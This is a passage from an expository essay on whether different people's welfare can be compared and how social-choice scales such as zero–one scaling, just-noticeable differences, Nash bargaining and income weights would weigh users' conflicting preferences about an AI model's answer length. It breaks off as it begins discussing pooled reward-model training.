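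People can also compare their own welfare before and after their personality changes. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that someone can correctly judge that they were happier at university than at school, even though their tastes changed in between. People also choose treatments for depression partly because the treatment will change what they want. If we can compare selves with different preferences, he argues, we can plausibly compare at least some different people. The two cases differ, though, because Ana remembers being her younger self and has never been Ben. Pivato claims only that crude comparisons are possible, such as judging that a woman whose family is healthy and safe is better off than a man whose family is dying in a concentration camp. He allows that if their circumstances were roughly equal, it might be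 impossible to tell who was happier. A disagreement about the length of an assistant's answers is surely closer to the second case.

### Would you rather be Ana or Ben?

Harsanyi also tried to derive comparisons from extended preferences. An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another, with each person's own tastes. For example, someone might prefer being Ana under policy A, with Ana's liking for long answers, to being Ben under policy B, with Ben's liking for short ones. Such a ranking at least has the form of an interpersonal comparison. If it also covered gambles, it would give an exchange rate between Ana's welfare and Ben's.

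Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that such preferences make sense, which isn't obvious because Ana can't be Ben. A deluded man can believe that he himself is David Hume without believing that two people are one, and a preference to be someone else can have the same form. Ana can have this preference while knowing who she is, just as a sick person can prefer being well while knowing that no cure exists.

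A harder problem is whose extended preferences to use. Harsanyi thought everyone's extended preferences are ultimately the same. Any difference between two people's preferences has causes, such as their genes and education. If we include all these causes in the description of each life, he argued, nothing is left to make people disagree about which life to prefer.

According to Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, this confuses what a person's preferences are about with what produces them. He considers someone whose taste for comfort over excitement grows with age. If $c$ is the amount of comfort in their life, $e$ the amount of excitement and $t$ their age, their utility might be

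$$U(c, e; t) = \frac{t}{100}\log c + \left(1 - \frac{t}{100}\right)\log e$$

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, $U$ rises from 3.79 at age 25 to 3.89 at age 50. Multiplying $U$ by $100/t$ gives another function that represents the same preferences between comfort and excitement at every age, but this one falls from 15.16 to 7.78. So although what the person prefers depends on their age, we can't tell from either function whether they would rather be 25 or 50.

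Harsanyi's argument contains the same mistake on a larger scale. We can include the causes of a financial adviser's values in the description of the adviser's life, but whoever judges that life still uses their own values. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with an adviser's values, because he cares about contributing to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite, and doubts that either of them is irrational or misinformed.

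If extended preferences differ, we need a way to combine them, and Greaves and Lederman show how badly this can go. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer policy D to policy E for themselves. Yet everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Ana under E than Ben under D, and would rather be Ben under E than Ana under D. Each person's ranking can be perfectly consistent, provided that Ana would rather have E if she were Ben, and Ben would rather have E if he were Ana. Now we adopt two principles that a preference theorist can hardly refuse. D is better for Ana than E if she prefers it for herself, and the same goes for Ben. And if everyone would rather be in one position than another, then it is the better position. With ≻ for "is better off than", the result is

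Ana under D ≻ Ana under E ≻ Ben under D ≻ Ben under E ≻ Ana under D

so Ana under D is better off than herself.

We could avoid the circularity by insisting that rational, informed people always accept each person's own preferences about that person's life. Greaves and Lederman reply that someone who thinks little of a banker's values might rationally prefer an academic career even for a version of herself who had those values. Alternatively, we could require everyone's extended preferences to respect whatever comparisons are true. But then a comparison can't be true if even one rational person has a strict preference against it, and a population the size of a country will nearly always include such a person. Finally, we could require rational extended preferences to match the true comparisons exactly. Everyone would then agree, but the account would be circular, because those preferences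 were supposed to be what made the comparisons true. Greaves and Lederman find this deeply unattractive.

These critics all accept that comparisons are possible. Greaves and Lederman regard it as a plain fact that they are both better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. Broome is sure that comparisons must be based on something other than preferences.

### Davidson on interpretation

In *Judging Interpersonal Interests* (1986), Davidson argued that we already use a common standard when we work out what another person wants. If Ana takes an umbrella, she may expect rain and want to stay dry, or she may be indifferent to rain and want something to lean on. Her behaviour reveals her desires only given her beliefs, and vice versa. An interpreter starts by assuming that Ana is mostly reasonable and mostly wants things the interpreter can recognise as worth wanting. The interpreter therefore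 uses their own values to work out Ana's preferences, and on Davidson's view, comparing her with Ben requires no separate step afterwards.

Davidson may well be right that nobody could understand a person whose desires had nothing in common with their own, but this doesn't give us a factor for converting one person's utilities into another's. An interpreter who doubles all of Ana's utilities still attributes the same beliefs to her and the same reasons for everything she does, so they understand her just as well as before. To get a conversion factor, we also have to assume that things with the same place in two people's lives, such as relief from pain or the company of a friend, have roughly the same value for both. That is close to the similarity postulate, but Davidson has a deeper reason for it than tidiness, since he thinks we couldn't identify people's desires in the first place without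 some such assumption.

### Is there a fact to discover?

Davidson hinted at a parallel between comparing people's welfare and translating a language, and List develops it. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" if the linguist adjusted other entries in the dictionary to fit. Quine held that no observation of the speakers could decide between the two dictionaries, and that there is no further fact about which is correct.

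A statement is underdetermined if it is consistent with the evidence but doesn't follow from it. It is indeterminate if, in addition, there is no fact of the matter. For example, the number of leaves on a particular oak at noon on some day in 1500 is underdetermined by any evidence we could now collect, but it isn't indeterminate, because the oak had a definite number of leaves. By contrast, there is no fact about where longitude zero really is, so no survey could discover it.

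A developer who picks a factor for converting between Ana's gain and Ben's can be wrong about it only if the relative size of the gains is a fact, like the number of leaves on a tree. In that case, better evidence would be worth having. If the relative size is set by convention, like longitude, critics can still complain that the chosen convention treats Ana unfairly.

List mainly concludes that comparisons would be possible even with indeterminacy. Translators manage very well with simple conventions, and we could likewise agree that the same observable reactions indicate the same welfare, or that certain states, such as severe deprivation, are equally bad for everyone. He regards such rules as non-arbitrary, though not purely empirical. The parallel with translation is weaker in one respect, because little is lost if a linguist chooses "rabbit" as a translation, whereas the choice of a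 welfare convention may decide whether Ana or Ben gets the policy they want, and simplicity seems a poor reason to give the one who doesn't.

How much evidence is relevant also depends on what welfare is. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, considers the theory that welfare is only the satisfaction of preferences, where a preference is satisfied if the world is as the person prefers it to be, whatever the person feels. On this theory, a scanner that detected pleasure would not be measuring welfare. Hausman argues that the only way left to compare people's welfare is the zero–one rule, which gives everyone's best option a 1 and everyone's worst a 0. He thinks this rule is unfair and that a theory of welfare has to allow ethically acceptable comparisons, so he rejects the theory rather than give up such comparisons.

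Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* (1996), replies that Hausman fails to show that the zero–one rule is the only option. She adds that his demand for acceptable comparisons, if correct, would also undermine other plausible accounts of a good life. Jacob Barrett later defended preference theories in *Interpersonal Comparisons with Preferences and Desires* (2019). Any such defence needs an account of a preference's strength that goes beyond its place in a ranking. A strong desire, for example, holds a person's attention and makes them work harder and mind more when they fail. If these effects are part of what it is to want something strongly, a preference theorist can use much of the evidence Little had in mind. Greaves and Lederman wonder whether the original mistake was to replace desires, which come in strengths, with preferences, which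 only rank one thing against another.

The most recent attempt to compare welfare using preferences alone is Caradonna and Raines's *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), which calls utilities comparable if some objectively defined change, such as one more unit of a particular good, always raises everyone's utility by exactly 1. If Ana's and Ben's utilities both go up by 1 with every extra dollar, whatever else they have, then dollars are a common unit. Some sets of utilities have no common unit. Others have several, which generally lead to different rankings for the group, and Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing among them takes further economic or ethical considerations. They also don't claim that the numbers reflect what anyone experiences, so a dollar could be a common unit for a millionaire and a cleaner even though the cleaner might get far more out of it.

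### The cost of refusing to compare

An assistant that serves Ana, Ben and Chloe must follow some policy even while philosophers disagree about whether people's welfare can be compared. The pragmatic case for comparing welfare rests mainly on this need, and it is stronger than it may look.

Robbins advised economists to recommend a change only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Switching from A to B fails this test, and so does switching from B to A. A developer who refuses to compare people's welfare therefore keeps whichever one the assistant already follows. Keeping A benefits Ana at the expense of Ben and Chloe, and keeping B does the reverse. Either way, some set of weights would have produced the same result, even though the developer never judged whose gain is larger.

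Economists have tried to avoid comparing people's welfare by measuring gains in money. Suppose Ana would pay up to \$30 to have A, while Ben and Chloe would each pay up to \$10 to have B. Ana could give Ben and Chloe \$12 each, and all three would prefer A with these payments to B without them. Under a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, the fact that Ana could do this is enough to recommend A, even if she never pays. But if Ana has ten times as much money as the others, her \$30 may matter less to her than \$10 matters to Ben. Greaves and Lederman say that the test depends on the unstated assumption that an extra dollar makes the same difference to everyone's welfare, however rich or poor they are. Pivato points out that measuring gains in money lets a wealthy minority buy its preferred policy.

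Replacing welfare with something easier to observe, such as income, health or legal rights, doesn't remove the difficulty either. Pivato notes that we then have to combine these goods into one index and justify using it for people with very different goals.

A sceptic can rightly answer that having to choose is no reason to believe a comparison. The developer could toss a coin or hold a vote, which B would win by two to one however much Ana cared. Fair procedures like these can settle what to do without anyone claiming to know whose gain is larger. But a coin toss is hard to defend when a small favour to one person would make another person lose their home, and most people would object to it because they compare the two losses. Pivato observes that rough comparisons settle many public decisions, such as whether to spend money on disaster relief and whether to quarantine a few people to protect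 millions. The pragmatic case is strong for decisions like these and much weaker for finely balanced choices like the one between A and B.

### Lerner's argument from ignorance

In *The Economics of Control* (1944), Abba Lerner agreed with Robbins that we can't tell who gets more satisfaction from a given income. He argued that, given this ignorance, dividing income equally gives the highest expected total satisfaction.

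Suppose we have \$100 to divide between Ana and Ben. One of them gets a satisfaction of $\sqrt{x}$ from $x$ dollars and the other gets $2\sqrt{x}$, and each is equally likely to be the one with the greater capacity.

| | 50 each | 80 to Ana, 20 to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Total if Ana has the greater capacity | 21.2 | 22.4 |
| Total if Ben has the greater capacity | 21.2 | 17.9 |
| Expected total | 21.2 | 20.1 |

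If we knew that Ana had the greater capacity, 80 to 20 would be the best possible division. But it gains only about 1.1 if we guess right and loses about 3.3 if we guess wrong. The loss is larger because each extra dollar adds less than the one before, so the \$30 that Ben gives up would have done more than the \$30 that Ana receives on top of her 50, unless her capacity is well above his. In general, the expected total from giving Ana $x$ dollars is

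$$\tfrac{3}{2}\sqrt{x} + \tfrac{3}{2}\sqrt{100 - x}$$

which is largest when $x$ is 50. Sen later showed that we don't even need the probabilities if we are cautious. An equal division also has the best worst case, here 21.2 against 17.9. And a little knowledge changes little. If there is a 60% chance that Ana has the greater capacity, the best division gives her about \$57.

The argument depends on four assumptions:

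- The total is fixed. Lerner accepted that equal sharing could weaken incentives and leave less to share, and he thought that policy had to balance the two.
- Everyone gets less from each extra dollar than from the one before.
- Our ignorance is symmetric, so that Ana is as likely as Ben to have any given capacity.
- We want the largest expected total, and the satisfactions of different people can be added on a common scale.

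Milton Friedman attacked the third in a 1947 review, arguing that ignorance can end. If someone discovered that a hundred Americans were far more efficient at turning money into pleasure than everyone else, Lerner's reasoning would require giving them enormous incomes. Friedman doubted that anyone drawn to the argument would accept this, and if they wouldn't, their belief in equality must have had some other source.

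The fourth assumption matters more for the dispute with Robbins. Lerner treated capacities as unknown quantities, but if comparisons are indeterminate, there is no unknown quantity to assign probabilities to. Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, similarly objected in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that "equal capacity for satisfaction" means nothing without a unit of satisfaction, so we can't adopt it even as an ethical assumption. Lerner's argument therefore works only for someone who already believes that comparisons have true answers but doubts that we can find them.

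It also doesn't determine how a developer should weigh Ana against Ben when they share one policy. Lerner's two people divide dollars, and a dollar is the same whoever holds it, so "equally ignorant about both" has a clear meaning. A developer can't divide policy A or B between people in this way, and we know Ana's utilities only on a scale that somebody chose. If we expect the same conversion factor for all three people, A has the higher expected total with Ana's original numbers, but B has the higher total if we halve them. We therefore have to choose a scale for each person before we can assume equal ignorance about their units.

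## Which common scales are on offer, and when does the choice between them matter?

A common scale is a rule that fixes everyone's conversion factors, so that we can add Ana's utilities to Ben's. Economists have proposed several such rules, which often, but not always, favour different policies. We assume for now that everyone's priority weight is 1, so any difference between people's weights comes from the scale. With Ben's and Chloe's weights at 1, A beats B whenever Ana's weight is above 2/3. Scales that give her weights of 1 and 3 therefore lead to the same policy. The choice between two scales matters only when they put her weight on opposite sides of 2/3.

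### Equal ranges and equal variances

Zero–one scaling gives each person's best option a 1 and their worst option a 0. If $M_i$ and $m_i$ are person $i$'s highest and lowest utilities, then

$$\tilde u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - m_i}{M_i - m_i}, \qquad c_i = \frac{1}{M_i - m_i}$$

Economists call the rule that adds up these rescaled utilities relative utilitarianism. If we double all of Ana's utilities, we also double her range, so her rescaled utilities stay the same. The rule therefore needs only each person's choices between lotteries. It also limits everyone's influence equally, since nobody can change the total by more than 1.

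Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. Their main change was to drop the part of the independence of irrelevant alternatives that prevents the group's ranking from depending on how strongly people prefer one option to another. Karni and Weymark (2024), who list six earlier derivations, start instead from Harsanyi's premises and add an impartiality condition for pairs of lotteries over which two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. This leads to zero–one scaling only if "equal strength" means an equal share of each person's range, and someone who thinks Ana has more at stake than Ben would not accept that definition.

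With only two options, zero–one scaling assigns a 1 to the option a person prefers and a 0 to the other, unless the person is indifferent. The result is then the same as a majority vote, which B wins.

Adding a third option, C, changes this, even if nobody would choose it. Suppose C is a policy of one-word answers, worth −7 to Ana and 0.5 each to Ben and Chloe. All three prefer B to C. Or suppose C is a policy of book-length answers, worth 0 to Ana and −9 each to Ben and Chloe. All three then prefer A to C.

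| Policies on the list | Ana's weight relative to Ben's | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 0.33 | 1 | 2 | B |
| With one-word answers (−7, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.10 | 1 | 2.7 | B |
| With book-length answers (0, −9, −9) | 3.33 | 2.8 | 2 | A |
| With both | 1 | 2.8 | 2.7 | A |

Ana's utilities for A and B are 3 and 0 in every row. Adding one-word answers as an option widens her range from 3 to 10, so the gap between A and B shrinks from her whole range to three tenths of it. Adding book-length answers widens Ben's and Chloe's ranges to 10, so the gap of 1 that each has between A and B becomes a tenth of the range. An option that everyone rejects can therefore determine whether A or B is chosen, because it can be somebody's worst option, and the worst option sets one end of that person's scale.

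Dhillon and Mertens begin their paper by quoting an argument that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, since we can't tell from A and B alone how strongly Ana prefers one to the other. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us which other options to use, and zero–one scaling uses them perversely. Ana would hate one-word answers, yet putting them on the list reduces her say over everything else. If Ben could add to the list, he could reduce Ana's influence by proposing policies that she hates and he can tolerate.

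We could prevent this by fixing the list in advance, perhaps as every policy the developer could lawfully deploy. Someone would then have to decide how bad the worst policy on the list should be for each person. A long list also doesn't help with people who have little at stake. If Ben barely cares what any assistant does, zero–one scaling stretches his mild preferences to the same range as those of someone whose job depends on what the assistant does.

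Equal-variance scaling uses the spread of a person's utilities over the whole list instead of the two extremes. With $n$ options and an average utility of $\bar u_i$,

$$c_i = \frac{1}{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \big(u_i(x) - \bar u_i\big)^2}$$

(Developers do something similar when they divide each annotator's bids by that annotator's spread.) Every option contributes to $s_i$, so the scale doesn't depend only on the best and worst options. In the examples with one-word and book-length answers, it gives Ana relative weights of 0.10 and 3.18, almost the same as under zero–one scaling.

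Its main fault is that the weights depend on how many times an option appears on the list. Suppose C is worth 0 to Ana and −1.5 each to Ben and Chloe. Over A, B and C, Ana's spread is 1.41 and Ben's is 1.03, so Ana's relative weight is 0.73 and A wins. If A is listed twice, with a trivial change of wording, Ana's spread rises to 1.5 and Ben's falls to 0.89. Her relative weight drops to 0.60, and B wins. Zero–one scaling gives her a relative weight of 0.83 with either list. A language model's possible answers include countless rewordings of one another, so it's hard to see what the correct number of copies would be.

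### Just-noticeable differences

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested a unit that doesn't depend on a list of options. "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable," he wrote. A just-noticeable difference, or jnd, is the smallest difference a person detects reliably, which psychologists usually take to mean 75% of the time.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that ordinary choices contain enough information to apply this idea. They use an example from the psychologist Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste the difference between a cup of coffee with $n$ grains of sugar and one with $n + 1$, so a person is indifferent at every step, but most people are not indifferent between no sugar and several thousand grains. Textbook models of choice rule this pattern out. Argenziano and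 Gilboa allow it by assuming that person $i$ prefers $x$ to $y$ only if the gap in utility exceeds a threshold:

$$x \succ_i y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u_i(x) - u_i(y) > \delta_i, \qquad c_i = \frac{1}{\delta_i}$$

If we double Ana's utilities, we must also double her threshold to predict the same choices. The number of thresholds between A and B therefore doesn't depend on which scale we started with.

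This is consistent with the claim that people's own choices can't show whose gain is larger. Choices can show that Ana's gain is three steps long and Ben's is one, but it is a further assumption that a step is worth as much to Ben as to Ana. Argenziano and Gilboa agree that some assumption of this kind is necessary.

They obtain it from an axiom called Consistency, which concerns changes to one person's bundle of goods while everyone else's bundle stays the same. Society must prefer such a change exactly when that person prefers it. If Ana can't notice the change, society must treat it as too small to matter. A change of one jnd for Ana is therefore right at society's own threshold, $\delta_0$. So is a change of one jnd for Ben, which means that the two changes count equally. For allocations that differ by whole numbers of jnds, Argenziano and Gilboa prove that society's utility must be

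$$W(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_i \frac{\delta_0}{\delta_i}\,u_i(x_i)$$

They summarise the axiom as "one person, one jnd". It is stronger than it looks. If society only had to respect the preferences people have, and could also count changes too small for them to notice, many other sets of weights would be possible, along with rules that aren't sums. Consistency also doesn't apply directly to A and B, because no choice between policies for a shared assistant leaves Ben and Chloe unaffected. A developer would have to take the thresholds from private goods, or from Ana's and Ben's choices between outputs, and assume that they also apply to A and B.

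Yew-Kwang Ng had derived the same weights in 1975 from a different axiom. He argued that if at least half the people prefer one option and nobody prefers the other, society should prefer it too. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this approves of taking a cent from Ben, who doesn't notice, and giving it to Ana, who does, which feels like deception. Ng still uses Edgeworth's idea to defend interpersonal comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, but his unit is a just perceivable increment of happiness. Someone could notice a difference between two cups of coffee and be no happier with either, so Ng's unit may differ from one inferred from choices.

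The jnd rule gives plausible answers in some familiar cases. A wheelchair user notices any extra distance between the car park and the office, while a colleague who walks may not, so the wheelchair user gets the reserved space. A starving person notices what ten cents will buy, while someone who spends \$500 a day hardly notices another dollar.

Counting just-noticeable differences (jnds) works badly when we divide one fine bottle of wine and one ordinary bottle between a connoisseur and a person who can barely tell them apart. The connoisseur perceives many jnds between the bottles and so gets the fine one, but probably learned to taste the difference by being rich enough to drink fine wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that tastes develop. In their two-period model, giving the novice some good wine now can raise the total number of jnds later, because two people will then appreciate it.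 But a person who can't develop a better palate would keep getting the ordinary bottle, and it isn't obvious that this person's enjoyment matters less.

Noise causes a further difficulty when the choices come from annotators. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks the better option 75% of the time when the gap in utility is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, so that gap is one jnd. Ana's gap of 3 is then 2.7 jnds, and Ben's and Chloe's gaps are 0.9 each, so A wins by 2.7 to 1.8. But if Ana is tired and picks A only 75% of the time, her gap shrinks to one jnd and B wins, even though she would enjoy long answers as much as ever.

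### Gains over a fallback

Nash's product rule for bargaining needs no exchange rate between people. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned it into a social welfare function in 1979. If $f$ is the fallback, the rule ranks options by

$$\prod_i \big[u_i(x) - u_i(f)\big], \quad\text{or equivalently by}\quad \sum_i \ln\big[u_i(x) - u_i(f)\big]$$

A small increase in Ana's utility raises the sum of logarithms by that increase divided by her gain over the fallback, so her weight is 1 over her gain. If the fallback is −2 for Ana and −1 for each of the others, policy A gives gains of 5, 1 and 1, so the weights are 1/5, 1 and 1. Under B everyone gains 2, so everyone's weight is 1/2. Because the weights depend on the option as well as the person, no fixed list of them describes the rule.

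Its appeal is that it favours people who have gained little so far. But a better fallback for Ana can change the winner from B to A. This makes sense in a negotiation, where someone with less to lose by walking away can demand more, though it is a strange way to find out whose gain is larger. If the fallback is having no assistant, a user with a good alternative gets more say than a user who depends on the assistant.

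The rule can also give one person a veto. If book-length answers are the fallback, B gives Ana no gain over the fallback, so B's product is 0 however much Ben and Chloe gain. Pivato adds that refusing to compare people's welfare doesn't reliably lead to good bargains, since some other solutions with attractive properties require such comparisons.

### Money and income weights

Cost–benefit analysis measures each person's gain by what they would pay for it. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, show that competitive markets also maximise a weighted sum of utilities, with weights that follow the principle of "one dollar one vote". Income weights are meant to correct for this. They multiply each person's dollars by

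$$\left(\frac{\text{reference income}}{\text{income}_i}\right)^{1.4}$$

| Income compared with the reference income | Weight on each dollar |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 6.96 |
| One half | 2.64 |
| The same | 1 |
| Double | 0.38 |
| Ten times | 0.04 |

The rationale is that an extra dollar does less for people who already have more money. An exponent of 1.4 means that when income rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.4%.

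Suppose again that Ana would pay \$30 for A and that Ben and Chloe would each pay \$10 for B. If all three have the reference income, A wins by 30 to 20. If Ana has ten times that income, her \$30 counts as \$1.19 and B wins by 20 to 1.19. The winner switches from A to B when Ana's income is about 34% above the others'. With an exponent of 1 it would switch at 50%, and with an exponent of 2 at 22%. So choosing between exponents of 1 and 2 changes this decision only if Ana's income is between 22% and 50% higher than Ben's and Chloe's.

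The formula assumes that any two people with the same income benefit equally from a dollar. This is Harsanyi's similarity postulate applied to money, and it's doubtful if, for example, one of two people on the same salary has heavy medical costs. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, reviews the methods economists use to estimate how the value of a dollar depends on income. Each method needs strong assumptions that people don't always recognise, and Hammitt concludes that the weights have to be a matter of judgment. He also points out that such weights are supposed to reflect both the effect of income on a person's wellbeing (the conversion factor) and the social value of improving that person's wellbeing (the priority weight). Someone who thinks a poor person's dollar should count 2.64 times as much could hold that it does 2.64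 times as much good, or that it does twice as much good and the poor should get 1.32 times the priority.

The United States government briefly recommended these weights. *Circular No. A-4* (2023), the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations, allowed agencies to use them with an exponent of 1.4 and the national median income as the reference. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024. The first weighted analysis in the Federal Register appeared that year, from the Food and Drug Administration, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective at assessing* (2025).

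Kenkel, an economist who commented on the draft, reports that an executive order rescinded the 2023 version of the guidance and reinstated the 2003 version, which has no such formula. Cordes (2026), one of the draft's peer reviewers, dates the rescission to January 2025, while *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates OMB's action to February. In Britain, the 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, described similar weights with an exponent of 1.3. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* refers to a newer edition from February 2026, so that figure may no longer be current.

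Economists had criticized the American weights well before the change of government. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that the peer reviewers mostly thought the changes to distributional analysis were ill-advised. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* argues that the weights could be very wasteful when agencies apply them to property losses. For example, \$100 of flood damage to a household on half the median income counts as \$264. An agency could then justify charging median-income taxpayers \$200 to prevent the damage, even though \$100 in cash would cover the household's loss.

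The same article warns that weighting can make protection against deadly risks unfair. If people's willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income, someone with double the median income would pay twice as much as the median person for the same reduction in risk. Multiplied by a weight of 0.38, this counts as 0.76 of what the median person would pay, so the weighted analysis puts a lower value on saving the richer person's life. The two effects cancel only if willingness to pay rises by 1.4% for each 1% rise in income.

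### Why one set of preferences can have several common units

The unit in cost–benefit analysis is a dollar, but other goods can be a common unit in the sense that Caradonna and Raines define. If $\varphi_t(x)$ is the situation that results from adding $t$ units of the good to situation $x$, their definition requires that, for every person $i$,

$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t$$

The good can be any change that we can describe without mentioning anyone's preferences and apply in larger or smaller amounts, such as a shift of probability from one outcome to another. Everyone must want more of it, and adding the same amount to two situations must never reverse anyone's preference between them. Once we choose such a good, each person's utilities are fixed except for the constant $b$.

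Ana, Ben and Chloe have no common unit for lotteries over A and B alone, because any shift of probability towards A is bad for Ben and any shift towards B is bad for Ana.

If policy C gives one-word answers, the group has many common units. One is moving one percentage point of probability from C to B, which benefits all three people. Another is moving one point from C to B and two points from A to B. This also benefits everyone, because Ana gains slightly more from the smaller chance of one-word answers than she loses from the smaller chance of long ones.

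| Shift that serves as the unit | Ana's gain | Ben's gain (and Chloe's) | Ana's weight relative to Ben's | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point from C to B | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.07 | B |
| One point from C to B and two points from A to B | 0.01 | 0.025 | 2.5 | A |

A person's conversion factor is 1 divided by their gain from the shift, so that everyone's gain from it becomes 1. We can describe both shifts objectively, and everyone welcomes both, but the scales based on them lead to opposite decisions.

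Caradonna and Raines then ask how a planner should combine utilities that do have a common unit. The planner may use only the comparisons of gains that the unit supports, and must satisfy versions of Arrow's axioms: independence of irrelevant alternatives, anonymity, and the condition that an option ranks higher if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. They prove that such a planner must rank options by the unweighted sum of utilities. The common unit lets the planner compare different people's gains, which Arrow's framework did not allow. But the theorem takes that unit as given, and its equal priority weights come from assuming anonymity.

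The choice of unit also explains much of the difference between the other scales. Caradonna and Raines consider lotteries over sums of money, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes. If the unit is a fixed shift of probability from some prizes to others, the planner maximises a weighted sum of lottery utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the weights depend on which shift we use. A shift from the worst prize to the best gives zero–one scaling.

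The product of gains over a fallback uses another kind of change, which raises the chances of every prize except the worst in the same proportion. Doubling those chances, for example, doubles everyone's expected gain over the worst prize. The logarithms of these gains then all rise by the same amount, and adding the logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the gains. Caradonna and Raines show that if people's preferences are varied enough, every other common unit for such lotteries combines these two kinds of change.

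Caradonna and Raines have less sympathy for adding up gains in money. In one of their examples, three households spend their incomes of 1, 1 and 2 on two goods, and a government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. If we measure every household's gains in money at the same reference prices, taxing the second good does less harm, with total losses of 1.31 against 1.55, but no common unit fits the resulting utilities. If we instead count each household's loss as a share of its spending, there is a common unit, and taxing the first good does less harm, with total losses of 0.65 against 0.88. Caradonna and Raines conclude that adding up the money amounts needs an ethical justification from outside. Counting in shares of spending surely needs one too, since the household with an income of 2 must lose twice as many dollars as another household for its loss to count equally.

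### What rough weights can settle

If we can't agree on a scale, we can still ask how many of the proposed scales lead to the same decision. The next table shows Ana's weight relative to Ben's under several rules. We assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes everyone's choices and that each unit of utility in the example is worth \$10 to the person concerned.

| Rule | With one-word answers on the list | With book-length answers on the list |
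|---|---|---|
| Zero–one scaling | 0.10 | 3.33 |
| Equal variance | 0.10 | 3.18 |
| Just-noticeable differences | 1 | 1 |
| Money, all with the same income | 1 | 1 |
| Income weights, Ana with double the income of the others | 0.38 | 0.38 |

If book-length answers are on the list and everyone has the same income, every weight is above 2/3, so A wins under every rule and the choice of scale doesn't matter. With one-word answers on the list, A wins under some rules but not others, so someone has to defend the choice of rule.

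In 1970, Sen developed this kind of check into a theory called partial comparability. He motivated it by asking whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans (Pivato 2010, *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*). We can answer without knowing anyone's exact conversion factor. If a million Romans each lost as many units as Nero gained, his weight would have to be more than a million times theirs for his gain to outweigh their losses.

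Sen's method starts from a set of lists of weights that we regard as reasonable, where each list gives one weight per person. It ranks one option above another only if the first has the higher weighted sum of welfare on every list. If the set allows any positive weights, the method can rank A above B only when nobody prefers B, which was Robbins's test. If the set contains a single list, the method ranks everything. In between, it ranks some pairs of options and leaves others undecided.

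The calculation is easy because a weighted sum is highest and lowest at the extremes of the weights' ranges. Suppose we think Ana's weight is between 0.9 and 3, and Ben's and Chloe's are each between 0.8 and 1.25. The worst case for A is Ana at 0.9 and the others at 1.25. A's total is then 2.7 and B's is 2.5, so A has the higher total throughout the range.

To explain where the range comes from, Pivato starts with comparisons of how well off people are, without any numbers. He describes a person by their state of mind and their circumstances together, and ranks such pairs where he can. In his 2009 paper he imposes only two conditions on the ranking. First, within a single state of mind, it must follow that person's own preferences about circumstances. Second, for any two people, whatever the circumstances of one, some circumstances must clearly make the other at least as well off, and some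 must clearly make the other no better off. Everything else can remain unranked, either because we don't know the answer or because there isn't one.

To find further comparisons, Pivato suggests that people may be good judges of others who are very like themselves. Ana may be able to compare her life with that of someone whose tastes differ slightly from hers. That person can do the same with someone a little less like Ana, and a chain of such judgments might eventually reach Ben. The method works only if different chains between Ana and Ben agree, and they may not. Small errors could also accumulate along a chain, and Pivato considers a weaker version in which people's judgments are accurate only for tiny differences.

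Even a very incomplete ranking can narrow the choice. Many options are efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that no alternative would benefit one person without harming another. Pivato shows that weak assumptions about comparisons between people can rule out most of these options. Finely balanced choices may still stay open. If a developer thinks that Ana's weight could be anything from 1/2 to 2, then A is better at one end of the range and B is better at the other. More research into Ana's welfare would help only if it could move one end of the range past 2/3. Evidence that her weight is at most 1, for instance, would cut the range by two thirds but wouldn't settle the choice, because the range would still include weights on both sides of 2/3.

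## What weights does training on pooled comparisons give people?

Developers who use pooled training fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons and let the fitting procedure resolve disagreements. They never choose a common scale for Ana, Ben and Chloe, but the fitted scores still rank A against B, and we can work out which weights would produce the same ranking. These weights depend on how many labels each person supplies, how consistently they choose and how large their differences in utility are. The weights also vary from one question to the next.

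### How labels turn into weights

So far the example has assumed that everyone's choices follow their utilities equally closely. To relax this, we give each person a choice precision $\beta_i$:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_i \Delta_i), \qquad \Delta_i = u_i(A) - u_i(B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

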